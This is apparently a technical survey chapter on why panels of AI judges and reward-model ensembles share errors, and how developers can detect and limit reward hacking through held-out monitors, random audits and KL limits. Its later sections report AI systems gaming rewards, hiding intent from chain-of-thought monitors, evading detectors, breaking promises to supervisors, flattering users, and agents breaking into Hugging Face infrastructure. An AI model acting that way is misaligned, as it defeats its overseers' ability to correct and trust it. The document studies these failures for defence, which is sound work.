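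$$\frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\,r\sigma^2}{k^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\bigl(1+(k-1)\,r\bigr)$$

If the errors were independent, *n* judges would give a variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of sources*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

The formula comes from survey sampling, where five members of one household tell a pollster less than five strangers would. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.39, it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.18. Adding judges soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*:

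| Judges | *r* = 0.10 | *r* = 0.39 | *r* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.04 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.05 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.6 | 1.05 |

The last column is roughly what a developer gets by asking one judge the same question repeatedly. Yang and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts from the same Qwen3 model. Using five votes from the smallest model instead of one raised accuracy from 46 to 48 percent.

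### Nine judges and a thousand items

The correlation of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli gave nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had already answered the same question, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. By that standard, the individual models were wrong on 28 to 36 percent of the pairs.

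Kohli's panel of nine judges reached 72.0 percent accuracy by majority vote, and its best member reached 71.8 percent alone. In a simulation, independent judges with the same error rates reached about 94 percent by majority vote, even after Kohli allowed for some items being harder than others. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 91 percent of the time.

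Choosing judge models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. The errors of two models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different companies. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Other ways of combining the votes also made little difference. The Dawid–Skene method, which assumes independent errors, did slightly worse than a plain vote on these items. Across four datasets, it closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy closed even less. A method that accounted for the correlations closed 21 percent of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a plain vote on another, so Kohli leaves it out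 of the main comparison.

### When the reference is in doubt

Some of these answers may be reasonable even though they were scored as errors. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and 22 had no majority answer among the 100 people. For example, if 45 people choose "neither", 40 choose "contradicts" and 15 choose "follows", a panel that answers "contradicts" is scored as wrong but agrees with a large minority.

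Errors in the reference also make judges look more alike than they are, because every judge who was right on an item appears wrong when the reference is wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that independent noise in the reference looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges. Suppose nine judges have independent errors with a variance of 1, and the reference has noise with a variance of 0.5. Measured against that reference, each judge's error has a variance of 1.5, and any two judges' errors have a covariance of 0.5. The apparent correlation is therefore one third, and the nine judges seem to provide only as much information as about 2.5 independent judges.

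This doesn't explain most of Kohli's result. The effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, and it was 1.99 on RewardBench, a set of paired answers with fixed correct choices. The 22-point gap in accuracy is less certain, because it depends on the assumption that independent judges could predict the most common human answer even when people were almost evenly split.

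Kohli also estimates that ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, which implies correlations of only 0.08 to 0.16. This comparison favours people because it treats their most common answer as the truth, so an error that most people share counts as correct. Kohli simulated the ten people by drawing labels at random from the pooled answers. A real annotation team shares a guideline, a vendor and perhaps a chatbot, so its errors are probably more correlated.

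### Where panels do help

An influential 2024 study by Verga and colleagues recommended panels of small, varied models over a single large judge. Kohli points out that the study compared panels with the average judge, and his own panel failed to beat the best judge. Both results can be true. The average is often the fairer comparison, because a developer needs trusted labels to find out which judge is best.

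*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) checked 12,726 synthetic product listings with 21 judges (seven models, each given three prompts). Each judge classified a stated attribute, such as colour, as correct, incorrect or impossible to tell from the text. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so their 21 votes were worth about 2.6 independent ones. The majority vote still matched the final labels 95 percent of the time and outperformed every individual judge.

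However, the scoring favours the panel. The program that wrote each listing also labelled it, and the team accepted that label without review whenever the majority agreed with it, which happened for 89 percent of listings. A single judge who correctly disagreed with the majority on one of these listings would have counted as wrong.

An expert then checked 100 of the accepted labels on which all 21 judges had agreed, and overturned none. This is better evidence, although finding no errors in 100 labels is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3 percent. These labels also had support from outside the panel, because the program had been told which attribute to write about and whether to state it correctly. The task was probably easier than Kohli's, since a listing often states a colour outright. The effective number measures how much a panel improves on one judge, but not how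 often that judge is right.

Another approach is to model the shared errors. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) assume that judges' scores reflect both an answer's true quality and hidden influences that affect several judges at once, such as a preference for longer answers. Their method uses the way scores vary together to separate direct links between particular judges from factors that affect many of them. It usually treats the strongest shared factor as quality and gives more weight to the judges that track it most closely.

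CARE had the lowest error on all six scoring datasets in the study. Its largest reported improvement was on UltraFeedback, where its error was 26.8 percent lower than that of a majority vote. Compared with a plain average, its error was about 9 percent lower on UltraFeedback and 17 percent lower on average across the six datasets.

CARE can fail when quality is not the strongest shared factor in the judges' scores. If a policy's answers vary more in length than in quality and every judge gives longer answers higher scores, CARE could identify length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers to identify the right factor when this is a risk.

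Afrin and Shihab prove that judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error without such outside evidence or further assumptions. Suppose every judge gives an answer 8 points. Its quality could be 8, or it could be 6 with every judge scoring it 2 points too high. Both cases produce the same scores and no disagreement between judges. Adding judges with the same error doesn't help, just as collecting more labels could not show whether a new weight on length was a bias or a preference.

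### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers have combined reward models, as they have AI judges, so that a policy cannot exploit one model's mistakes. In the early work that Afrin and Shihab summarise, from 2023 and 2024, ensembles often reduced this problem but did not eliminate it, because all members shared some errors. Ensembles worked better when their members already differed before reward-model training than when they differed only in that training.

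A developer can average the members' scores, subtract a penalty when they disagree, or use the lowest score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that the lowest score protects against overrating as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the answer. If three members give a padded answer 8, 8 and 3, the average is 6.3 and the lowest score is 3. If all three give it 8, every rule returns 8.

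The ensembles that take the least compute to train share almost all their parameters. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) attaches ten small scoring layers to one frozen copy of Gemma 2B, which has over two billion parameters, and trains only the 20,480 parameters in those layers. The layers can weight the model's internal features differently, but if those features don't distinguish a sound argument from a fluent one, none of the layers can.

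Training whole copies of a model on different data lets them diverge more. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), several copies of one model supplied the reward and soon began to give different answers. Accuracy improved only marginally from two copies to four, then levelled off or fell slightly at eight. Shared errors may not be the main reason, because the total number of sampled answers was fixed, so each of the eight copies could produce only two.

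The choice of base model makes a more lasting difference. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one based on Llama to variants of "Freedom". When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data, the gap narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. With another dataset, it took about 100,000 comparisons to offset most of the difference between Gemma and Llama, but the same number did not close the gap between either model and Qwen.

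Using several base models should therefore produce ensemble members that differ, but their differences need not be errors that cancel out. Neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a mistake, so a gap between these two reward models doesn't show that either is faulty. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) deliberately uses such differences, fitting a small ensemble so that the share of members preferring an answer matches the share of annotators who prefer it. Ensembles of two to four members matched the annotators' votes better than any single reward model that always picks one side could. Disagreement in such an ensemble represents differences between people, so it should not be treated as a fault.

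Afrin and Shihab tested how much an ensemble of judges improves answer selection. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five judges chose among them. Selecting by the judges' average score gave a correct answer for 10 percent of the problems, about three percentage points more than the individual judges' average. About 37 percent of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. None of five alternatives to the plain average, including CARE and using the lowest score, was detectably better, although a test this small could miss a modest improvement.

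### Sources that could fail differently

Judges with different designs may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examines Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On the items behind 84 of Jev's most confident errors, three language models gave the same wrong answer in 96 percent of their verdicts, compared with about 50 percent expected if the errors were independent. For a second model of Jev's kind, the figures were 86 and 48 percent.

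Human disagreement may explain part of this overlap, because most of the confident errors were on items where the raters had not agreed. Rao and Callison-Burch also suggest that the raters followed unwritten conventions missing from the criteria that every judge received. If so, the shared criteria caused the overlap, and changing the model would not fix it. Training data may be another link, because the second model's developers labeled some of its training examples with a model from the same family as one of the three judges.

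Giving judges new information can reduce shared errors more than adding another judge. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) asked three small models to judge factual claims, some with an altered number or name. Working from memory, all three models accepted the same 16 percent of wrong-number claims that a stronger model could recognise as false, about three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. When the models could read a trusted passage about each claim, they never all accepted the same false claim.

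Only 3 percent of claims with a wrong name were accepted by all three models, even though the average correlation was almost the same as for wrong numbers (0.37 compared with 0.40). Two panels with similar effective numbers can therefore differ greatly in how often all their members fail together, so a developer needs to measure both the effective number and the rate of joint failure.

Checking only the claims on which judges disagree would miss the worst cases, in which every judge makes the same error. In Zhou and Lin's trial, a majority vote accepted 43 percent of claims with altered numbers. Sending disputed claims for checking reduced this to 20 percent, and every judge had accepted the altered claims that remained.

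The trusted passages were a best case. When a simple search program supplied the evidence for scientific claims instead, the panel's acceptance of false claims still fell from 21 percent to about 2 percent, but its acceptance of true claims fell from 60 percent to about 30 percent. Evidence also made the panel more likely to accept claims that contradicted themselves. It accepted 14 percent of them when it had a passage to compare them with and only about 1 percent without one.

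Running code also provides information that a reader lacks. A confident explanation doesn't affect whether a program passes its tests, but a faulty program can pass if the tests that would catch the fault are missing. If a language model writes both the program and its tests, it may make the same mistake in both. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write 30 small programs to score answers for qualities such as structure and readability. Adding eight of these programs to the panel reduced its error further, even though the programs had crude biases of their own.

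Experts can notice a dangerous drug interaction that lay annotators and AI judges all miss, but experts with the same training may share an outdated belief. A developer could also check feedback against delayed outcomes, such as whether a code change is still in use after a month or whether users say a week later that the advice they received was good. These outcomes arrive too late for most training updates and have many causes, so they are better for auditing the faster sources than for replacing them.

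One independent source can be worth more than any number of additional similar judges. Suppose nine judges are worth 2.18 independent votes, and a developer adds a source that is as accurate as one judge but has unrelated errors. If the new source gets about 31 percent of the total weight, the combination is worth 3.18 votes, while adding more similar judges could never raise it above 2.6. If all ten sources get equal weight, the total rises only to about 2.6. If nine judges approve a program that crashes when it runs, the usual rule for isolating faults would identify the test run as faulty, so the developer also has to override that rule.

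### When no single source is at fault

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how feedback can go wrong even when every source works as before. Each of the update's changes, including a new reward based on user ratings, better use of memory and fresher data, had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the primary reward enough to make the model flatter users.

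In an invented example, the primary reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the user-rating reward gives them 0.2 and 0.9. With all the weight on the primary reward, the honest answer scores 0.4 higher. If the weights change to 60 percent for the primary reward and 40 percent for user ratings, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. The policy now learns to flatter, although neither source has changed its scores.

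OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the pre-launch tests with favourable results measured it. Some expert testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style, although some also sensed that something was off. The company still completed the launch on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, so the company changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

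Monitoring each source separately probably would not have prevented this. OpenAI doesn't report having such a monitor, so this is an inference. If the company had re-scored a fixed set of old answers with each reward separately, the scores would probably have stayed the same and triggered no alarm, because the fault was in how OpenAI combined the rewards, not in any one of them.

Comparing the rewards on new answers might have worked better. As the policy became more flattering, its user-rating reward should have risen while its primary reward rose more slowly or fell. A monitor could have detected the growing gap, but with only two sources it could not have determined which to trust. Adding the user trial as a third source could have made things worse, because the trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings. The trial and the user-rating reward would then both have favoured the new model,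 and a majority rule would have identified the primary reward as the faulty source. The expert testers would also have been outvoted, as they were in practice.

A more useful check would apply the fixed test items to the combined reward. Before training, a developer could score pairs of honest and flattering answers with the old weights and the new ones, and see whether the preferred answer changes. In the example above, the preferred answer changes when the primary reward's weight drops below about 64 percent. This check takes little effort because it needs no new model, but it covers only the qualities someone thought to include in the pairs.

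Changes to memory or training data are harder to check this way because they can alter the policy without altering the reward. To find out whether a combination of changes caused the problem, a developer would have to train versions that each leave out one change and compare them with the full update. This takes one extra training run per change and still may not separate every interaction. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committing to block launches over behavioural problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and the metrics look good.

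## When training optimises against the feedback

Answers that every feedback source overrates are usually rare, so they do little harm if a developer only reads the scores. Training on the scores can make such answers common, because it compares many outputs and reinforces the high-scoring ones, including those that the sources overrate, over thousands of repetitions. This *adaptive optimization pressure* corrects the mistakes that the sources notice and keeps the ones they miss, which breaks the assumption that faults do not depend on the detector.

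### A failure without a faulty source

Suppose five AI judges score medical answers. If a broken parser garbles one judge's verdicts, the errors are unrelated to what the policy writes, and comparison with the other four judges reveals them. An attacker who takes over two judges can choose the errors carefully, but the other three judges are still right. Because fewer than half the judges are compromised, the theorem of Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi still guarantees that the developer can recover the true score, provided that the healthy judges agree.

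A policy can mislead all five judges without taking over any of them. For example, it may happen to cite an invented clinical trial that all five accept as evidence. They then overrate the answer, and training makes such citations more frequent. The theorem doesn't protect against this because it requires a limit on the number of wrong sources. An attacker is limited by the difficulty of breaking into each source, but every judge reads the policy's answer. If six more judges were added and they also accepted the trial as evidence, all eleven would be wrong.

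Re-scoring anchor items doesn't help either. The judges have not changed, and none of the saved answers cites an invented trial, because the developer saved them before the policy started doing this.

### Choosing the best of 64 answers

A small model shows how selection turns a shared error into apparent progress. Suppose judge *j* gives an answer the score

$$s_j = q + c + e_j$$

where *q* is the answer's quality, *c* is an error that all the judges share, and *e<sub>j</sub>* is the judge's private error. All of these are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The policy writes 64 answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest average score from five judges.

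Averaging five private errors reduces their variance to 0.1, so the average score has a variance of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 1.265. The highest of 64 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the winner's score 2.96 points above that of a typical answer. With normal distributions, each component contributes to this gain in proportion to its variance:

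| Component | Variance in the average score | Gain from selection |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1.0 | 1.85 |
| Shared error | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| Average private error | 0.1 | 0.19 |

The developer sees a gain of almost three points, but quality accounts for only 1.85 of them.

Comparing the judges' scores doesn't reveal the problem, because subtracting one score from another leaves only the difference between the judges' private errors. Selection raises every judge's private error by the same 0.19 on average, so the expected differences stay at zero. If the errors are normally distributed, the typical size of the disagreements doesn't change either.

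A larger panel barely changes this. Selecting with one judge would add 1.66 of quality, 0.83 of shared error and 0.83 of private error. Going from one judge to five removes most of the private error but slightly increases the shared error, because selection now follows the shared part of the scores more closely. An unlimited number of such judges would add 1.91 of quality and 0.96 of shared error. (Five of them have an effective number of only 1.7.)

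Because this example uses a normal distribution, harder selection always raises quality and error in the same proportion. When errors have heavier tails, meaning rare but very large errors, harder selection can lower the average gain in quality. Suppose the shared error is zero for 99 answers in 100 and 7.1 points for the other one, such as an answer with a convincing fake citation. The variance is still about 0.5, but a group of 64 answers now has a 47 percent chance of containing a flawed answer, which will almost certainly win whatever its quality. The average gain in quality falls from about 1.5 points with groups of 25 to 1.25 with groups of 64 and 0.9 with groups of 128.

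In this version, quality recovers somewhat in very large groups, because the winner can then be the best of several flawed answers. If flaws can be arbitrarily large and their tail is much heavier than that of quality, quality doesn't recover, and the winner's expected quality falls back towards that of a random answer. The judges' disagreement still doesn't change, since the flaw adds the same amount to every judge's score. Heavy tails in the *private* errors would be easier to notice, because the winners would often be answers that one judge wildly overrated, and disagreement would grow.

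### The same blind spot in control theory

Control engineers know a version of this problem in which an attacker changes sensor readings without changing the residuals. Sheikhi and colleagues describe all the inputs and readings that a healthy linear plant could produce as a flat surface. A residual measures how far the actual data lie from that surface. In their simplest example, a plant with input *u* and reading *y* obeys

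$$\frac{dy}{dt} + y = u, \qquad \text{so the residual is} \qquad r = \frac{dy}{dt} + y - u$$

If someone adds a false signal *a* to the reading, the residual changes by *da/dt* + *a*. This sum is zero for any signal that decays as *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>, so adding such a signal leaves the residual unchanged. The false readings are then identical to the correct readings of the same healthy plant started from a higher value.

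The general condition appears in a proof by Chong, Wakaiki and Hespanha, in *Observability of linear systems under adversarial attacks*. Let *A* describe how the plant evolves and *C<sub>i</sub>* what sensor *i* reads. Nobody can detect the false signals from the readings if, for some difference *x*<sub>0</sub> in the starting state, they satisfy

$$a_i(t) = C_i\,e^{At}x_0 \ \text{ on every corrupted sensor}, \qquad C_i\,e^{At}x_0 = 0 \ \text{ on every other sensor}$$

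The corrupted sensors report a change that could really have happened in the plant, and the remaining sensors would not have detected that change even if it had happened.

A shared error has the same form, because the judges give the overrated answer the scores that a better one would get.

### How much of the reward is real

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton described *reward model overoptimization*, in which a policy's score from a learned reward model and its true quality move apart in a predictable way as training continues. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of the gain in reward is real. They trained small policies (1 to 2 billion parameters) against reward models of similar size, and used the average of two larger reward models as the measure of true quality. After putting both on the same scale, they calculated

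$$\text{capture index} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain in quality}}{\text{gain in reward}}$$

An index of 0 means the whole gain is real, and an index of 1 means none of it is. In the example with normal errors, the index would be 0.375. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues found values from 0.41 to 0.66 across four pairings of policy and reward model. In one run, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600, because quality levelled off at around step 370 while the reward kept rising. Quality did not collapse in these runs, but much of the later training did not improve it.

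What the policies learned depended on the reward model. Neither reward model could check facts, but the one based on Qwen gave higher scores to confident details, and the one based on Llama gave higher scores to a show of diligence. Policies trained against the Llama-based model left 67 and 98 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10 and 21 percent before training, and usually explained how to look the answer up instead. Policies trained against the Qwen-based model invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97 to 100 percent of tests. This was a smaller increase, because they had already done so in 83 and 95 percent of tests before training.

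Sycophancy did not grow. Both reward models gave about the same reward whether or not an answer adopted a user's wrong suggestion, even though answers that did were much worse. Training therefore encouraged neither more sycophancy nor less. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) gives a theoretical result that fits this finding. It proves, under five assumptions, that an optimised agent puts too little effort into qualities its evaluation doesn't cover. For developers, errors that earn reward matter more than errors the reward model overlooks, because training amplifies the first kind, while the second may merely persist.

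Wang and colleagues measure true quality with two larger reward models. Any error these share with the smaller reward models counts as quality, so the real capture index could be higher. As a check, two judge models from another family compared pairs of answers and agreed with the larger reward models about 86 percent of the time.

Models can learn to mislead human judges too. In 2024 research cited by Wu, the answers of models trained on human approval became more convincing without becoming more correct. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) found that as reinforcement learning led models to violate their constitution (a list of principles for their behaviour), they wrote more reasoning that justified the violations. An AI judge with access to the constitution could measure this increase, but the paper warns that such justifications can also mislead the monitors that developers use to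 check a model's reasoning.

### Policies that respond to what the grader rewards

A policy can benefit from a judge's errors without representing the judge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI, studies policies that do represent the judge. The paper defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, where a grader is any automated process that scores the model's outputs.

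Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a reward-seeker and a model that shares the developer's aims behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. Telling a model that the grader rewards something else doesn't distinguish them well, because a capable model may recognise the test and do what it thinks the tester wants. Højmark and colleagues therefore change the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts.

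They do this with two copies of the model. One copy learns, for example, that the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. The other copy learns the reverse. If *R* is the share of programs in which a copy uses the first style, the measure is the difference in log-odds between the copies:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader prefers it, users do not}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{users prefer it, grader does not})$$

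A positive value means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents have to describe both preferences, because a model that learned only about the grader's might reasonably infer that users shared it.

The team applied this test to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

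A further test asked the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then gave it a task it could finish only by using the tool. This is how often two of the checkpoints broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2 in log-odds. A developer who saw the late checkpoint keep its promise 91 percent of the time might conclude that it was honest, but its honesty depended largely on a belief about grading.

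Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests also became more sensitive to the grader's preferences. In a short programming test, the average shift in style towards what the grader preferred rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but it failed on three of four tests for the model trained to please users. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo may not have become a reward-seeker, or the implanted beliefs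 may not have taken hold, a problem that Højmark and colleagues say would be hard to rule out on a new model. Either way, the o3 result shows only that reinforcement learning can have this effect.

Reward-seeking matters for fault detection because a reward-seeking policy could treat a detector as another grader and behave well wherever it expected to be checked. Højmark and colleagues suggest using their measure as an early warning during training, since a sudden rise might mean that the grader is rewarding something the model recognises as unintended. This would take a lot of compute, as they needed 36 fine-tuned models for each o3 checkpoint.

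### Putting a monitor in the reward

A developer with a detector for bad behaviour may want to add its verdict to the reward as a penalty. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) analyses the incentives this creates when the detector is imperfect. Suppose an agent earns an average reward of 1 by breaking a safety rule and 0.6 by following it, and the detector catches 10 percent of violations. The penalty must exceed 4 for following the rule to earn more on average. If further training reduces the detection rate to 2 percent, the penalty must exceed 20.

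Baum argues that more training can therefore make an agent less safe, because the agent gets better at avoiding detection. Separate safety training may not fix this if the agent can tell it apart from ordinary tasks and learns to follow the rules only during that training. A better monitor would help, but Baum expects it only to prolong the contest between monitor and agent.

In experiments, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that policies can learn to evade monitors during training. But when penalties were weak, the policy learned to exploit the reward despite them, without first learning to avoid detection. Penalties suppressed this behaviour only when they made up a larger part of the total reward.

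*hacktrace* (2026) is the strongest evidence here for using a detector as a penalty. The experiment penalised a policy when a detector found that it had cheated on a programming task. Cheating fell to 1.5 percent with a penalty weight of 10, but was still 81 percent after 120 training steps with a weight of 0.5. With a weight of 1, the policy still cheated in about a third of cases at step 120, but with continued training, cheating fell to zero in steps 260 to 360. A comparison policy, whose penalty relied on the model's own reports of cheating, still cheated about half the time.

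More training therefore doesn't always teach a policy to evade its monitor. But the experiment was short, and the detector looked for a known kind of cheating that hidden tests could confirm. Baum's argument is stronger when the developer doesn't know what to look for.

### Keeping a detector out of the reward

The alternative is to keep the detector separate, so that training never rewards the policy for satisfying it. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could detect cheating by a stronger model, o3-mini, by reading its reasoning. Including such a monitor in the reward improved agents when the optimisation was light. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the finding, models learn to hide their intent with more optimisation, and the developer loses a useful detector.

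How much a held-out detector can reveal depends on whether it shares the errors of the judges used for selection. In the example with 64 answers, a sixth judge that played no part in selection but had the same shared error as the other five would score the winners 2.78 points above a typical answer, compared with 2.96 for the panel. A developer could easily miss that gap of 0.19. A held-out source without the shared error would score the winners only 1.85 points above a typical answer, and the gap of 1.11 would be obvious. OpenAI's user trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update had the same weakness as the sixth judge.

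The drawback is that the developer cannot train directly on the detector's verdicts. An alarm is instead a reason to stop training, find the cause and repair the reward. Detectors can also influence training indirectly. A developer who trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alarms has selected for passing the detector, although this pressure is far weaker than that from thousands of training updates. Keeping a second detector for the final decision would reduce the problem.

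### Fresh labels on current outputs

New labels can correct reward model errors that arise when the policy's outputs move away from those the reward model was trained on. Wang and colleagues cite Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), who found that repeated rounds of RLHF reduce overoptimization, with a smaller benefit each time. Wang and colleagues also found that training the reward model on more comparisons makes it harder to exploit, even without new rounds. When they selected the best of 64 answers, the capture index fell from 0.42 with 5,000 training comparisons to 0.17 with 80,000.

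Detecting the problem takes far fewer labels than correcting it. Suppose experts in the example score answers with private errors as large as one judge's, but without the shared error. If they scored 20 of the winning answers, they would estimate the 1.1-point gap with a standard error of about 0.23. The developer has to include high-scoring answers in the sample, because the shared error averages 0.93 among the winners and zero among answers in general.

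Fresh labels don't help when the labellers repeat the same mistake. If a policy has learned to write convincing but wrong answers, asking more people whether they are convinced will reinforce that behaviour. Preferences that the policy has influenced are even harder to detect, because the labellers sincerely approve of the answers. Experts with time and reference material can catch some of these errors, but they are slow and expensive.

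### Random audits

An audit checks some of the policy's outputs with a better but more expensive source. Wang and colleagues tested audits during training. Each answer was audited with probability *p*. The audit replaced the answer's reward with the better source's score, and subtracted a fine *F* if the ordinary reward had been far too high. They varied *p* and *F* together, keeping *pF* at 1 so that the expected fine stayed the same.

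Two judges from a different model family then compared each trained policy with its starting point:

| Audits | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| None | 66.6% |
| Random, 2% of answers, fine of 50 | 67.2% |
| Random, 20% of answers, fine of 5 | 71.4% |
| Targeted, 8.2% of answers in practice, fine of 20 | 73.1% |

Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones, partly because a rare, very large fine lets a few answers dominate an update. Economists might have expected all the random audits to work equally well, since the average penalty was the same.

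The targeted audits checked answers that the training reward model scored much higher than a second reward model did. They gave the best win rate in the table, but about the same benefit per audit as random audits. The developer also had less control over the number of audits, because Wang and colleagues had set the threshold to audit 5 percent of answers, but the gap between the two reward models widened as the policy changed. The selection example predicts this widening when only one judge supplies the reward, because that judge's private error then grows relative to the other's.

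There was also a slight surplus of answers just below the threshold for a targeted audit (3.7 percent, compared with 0.1 percent under random audits), though the difference could be due to chance. Policies may therefore learn to stay below a threshold they can anticipate, as taxpayers do. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) identifies another risk of targeting. If people check surprising answers more often, the model has an incentive to give answers close to what they already believed.

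Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, prove that rare random audits can deter every type of agent if three conditions hold: the evidence of misconduct survives attempts to conceal it, the agent cannot learn in advance what the auditor will check, and the penalty can be larger than the reward for the task. If an agent can erase the evidence easily enough, no penalty or audit rate will deter every type.

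Gans and Holden apply this to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On tasks the agents could not solve legitimately, they expected to lose at most the credit for the task if caught, so a prohibited attempt was never worse than giving up. If an agent were rewarded for stopping and reporting that it cannot finish, a prohibited attempt could leave it worse off than stopping.

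They also show that stronger auditing can lower the share of remaining violations that auditors catch, because agents that still misbehave work harder to conceal it. A fall in failed audits may therefore reflect fewer violations or better concealment. For ordinary feedback, the first condition is the hardest to meet. An invented clinical trial leaves evidence only if the auditor tries to look it up, and an auditor who shares the judges' mistake will approve the answer.

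The other obstacle is cost. Wang and colleagues' training runs produced about 307,000 answers each, so auditing 5 percent of them would take more than 15,000 expert judgments. Their auditors were reward models, which are cheap but fallible. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies how to spend a fixed budget of audits by a stronger verifier. It tests whether measurements on a frozen policy can predict which choice of audits will suppress cheating. This approach best suits tasks such as programming, where a stronger verifier exists.

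### Penalising disagreement and limiting optimisation

Some developers subtract a penalty when judges disagree. In the selection example, subtracting one standard deviation of the five scores would reduce the gain in quality from 1.85 to about 1.82. The spread of the scores there carries no information about quality or shared error, so the penalty only adds noise. The penalty does help when private errors have heavy tails, because it rejects answers that one judge wildly overrates.

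Using the lower of two scores also penalises disagreement, because the lower score equals the average minus half the difference. Wang and colleagues tried this with reward models from two families. The resulting policy won 61.4 percent of its comparisons, less than the 66.6 percent for a policy trained on a single reward model. Its answers also grew to 728 tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of one). This shows that a policy can score well on two reward models and still get worse by other measures, but two seeds and one pair of small reward models are too few to show that the method always fails.

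A length penalty did no better. It kept answers short but reduced the win rate to 60.4 percent. Length accounted for an estimated 14 to 30 percent of the reward not justified by quality, and suppressing it left the other errors in place.

Limiting how far the policy can move from its starting point restricts every kind of exploitation, including kinds nobody has identified. This distance is usually measured by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original and current policies give to their outputs. When selecting one of *n* answers, the divergence is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 3.2 for 64 answers and 0.6 for four. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, quality fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak with a weak penalty on this distance, and by 0.007 or less with stronger penalties.

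Limiting selection also reduces the improvement in quality. In the normal example, selecting from four answers adds only 0.41 of shared error and 0.81 of quality, and the proportion of error stays the same. A limit is much more valuable when large shared errors are rare, because stopping at 25 answers gives better results than continuing to 128. A developer usually doesn't know which case applies, and would need a source outside the reward to see when quality stops rising.

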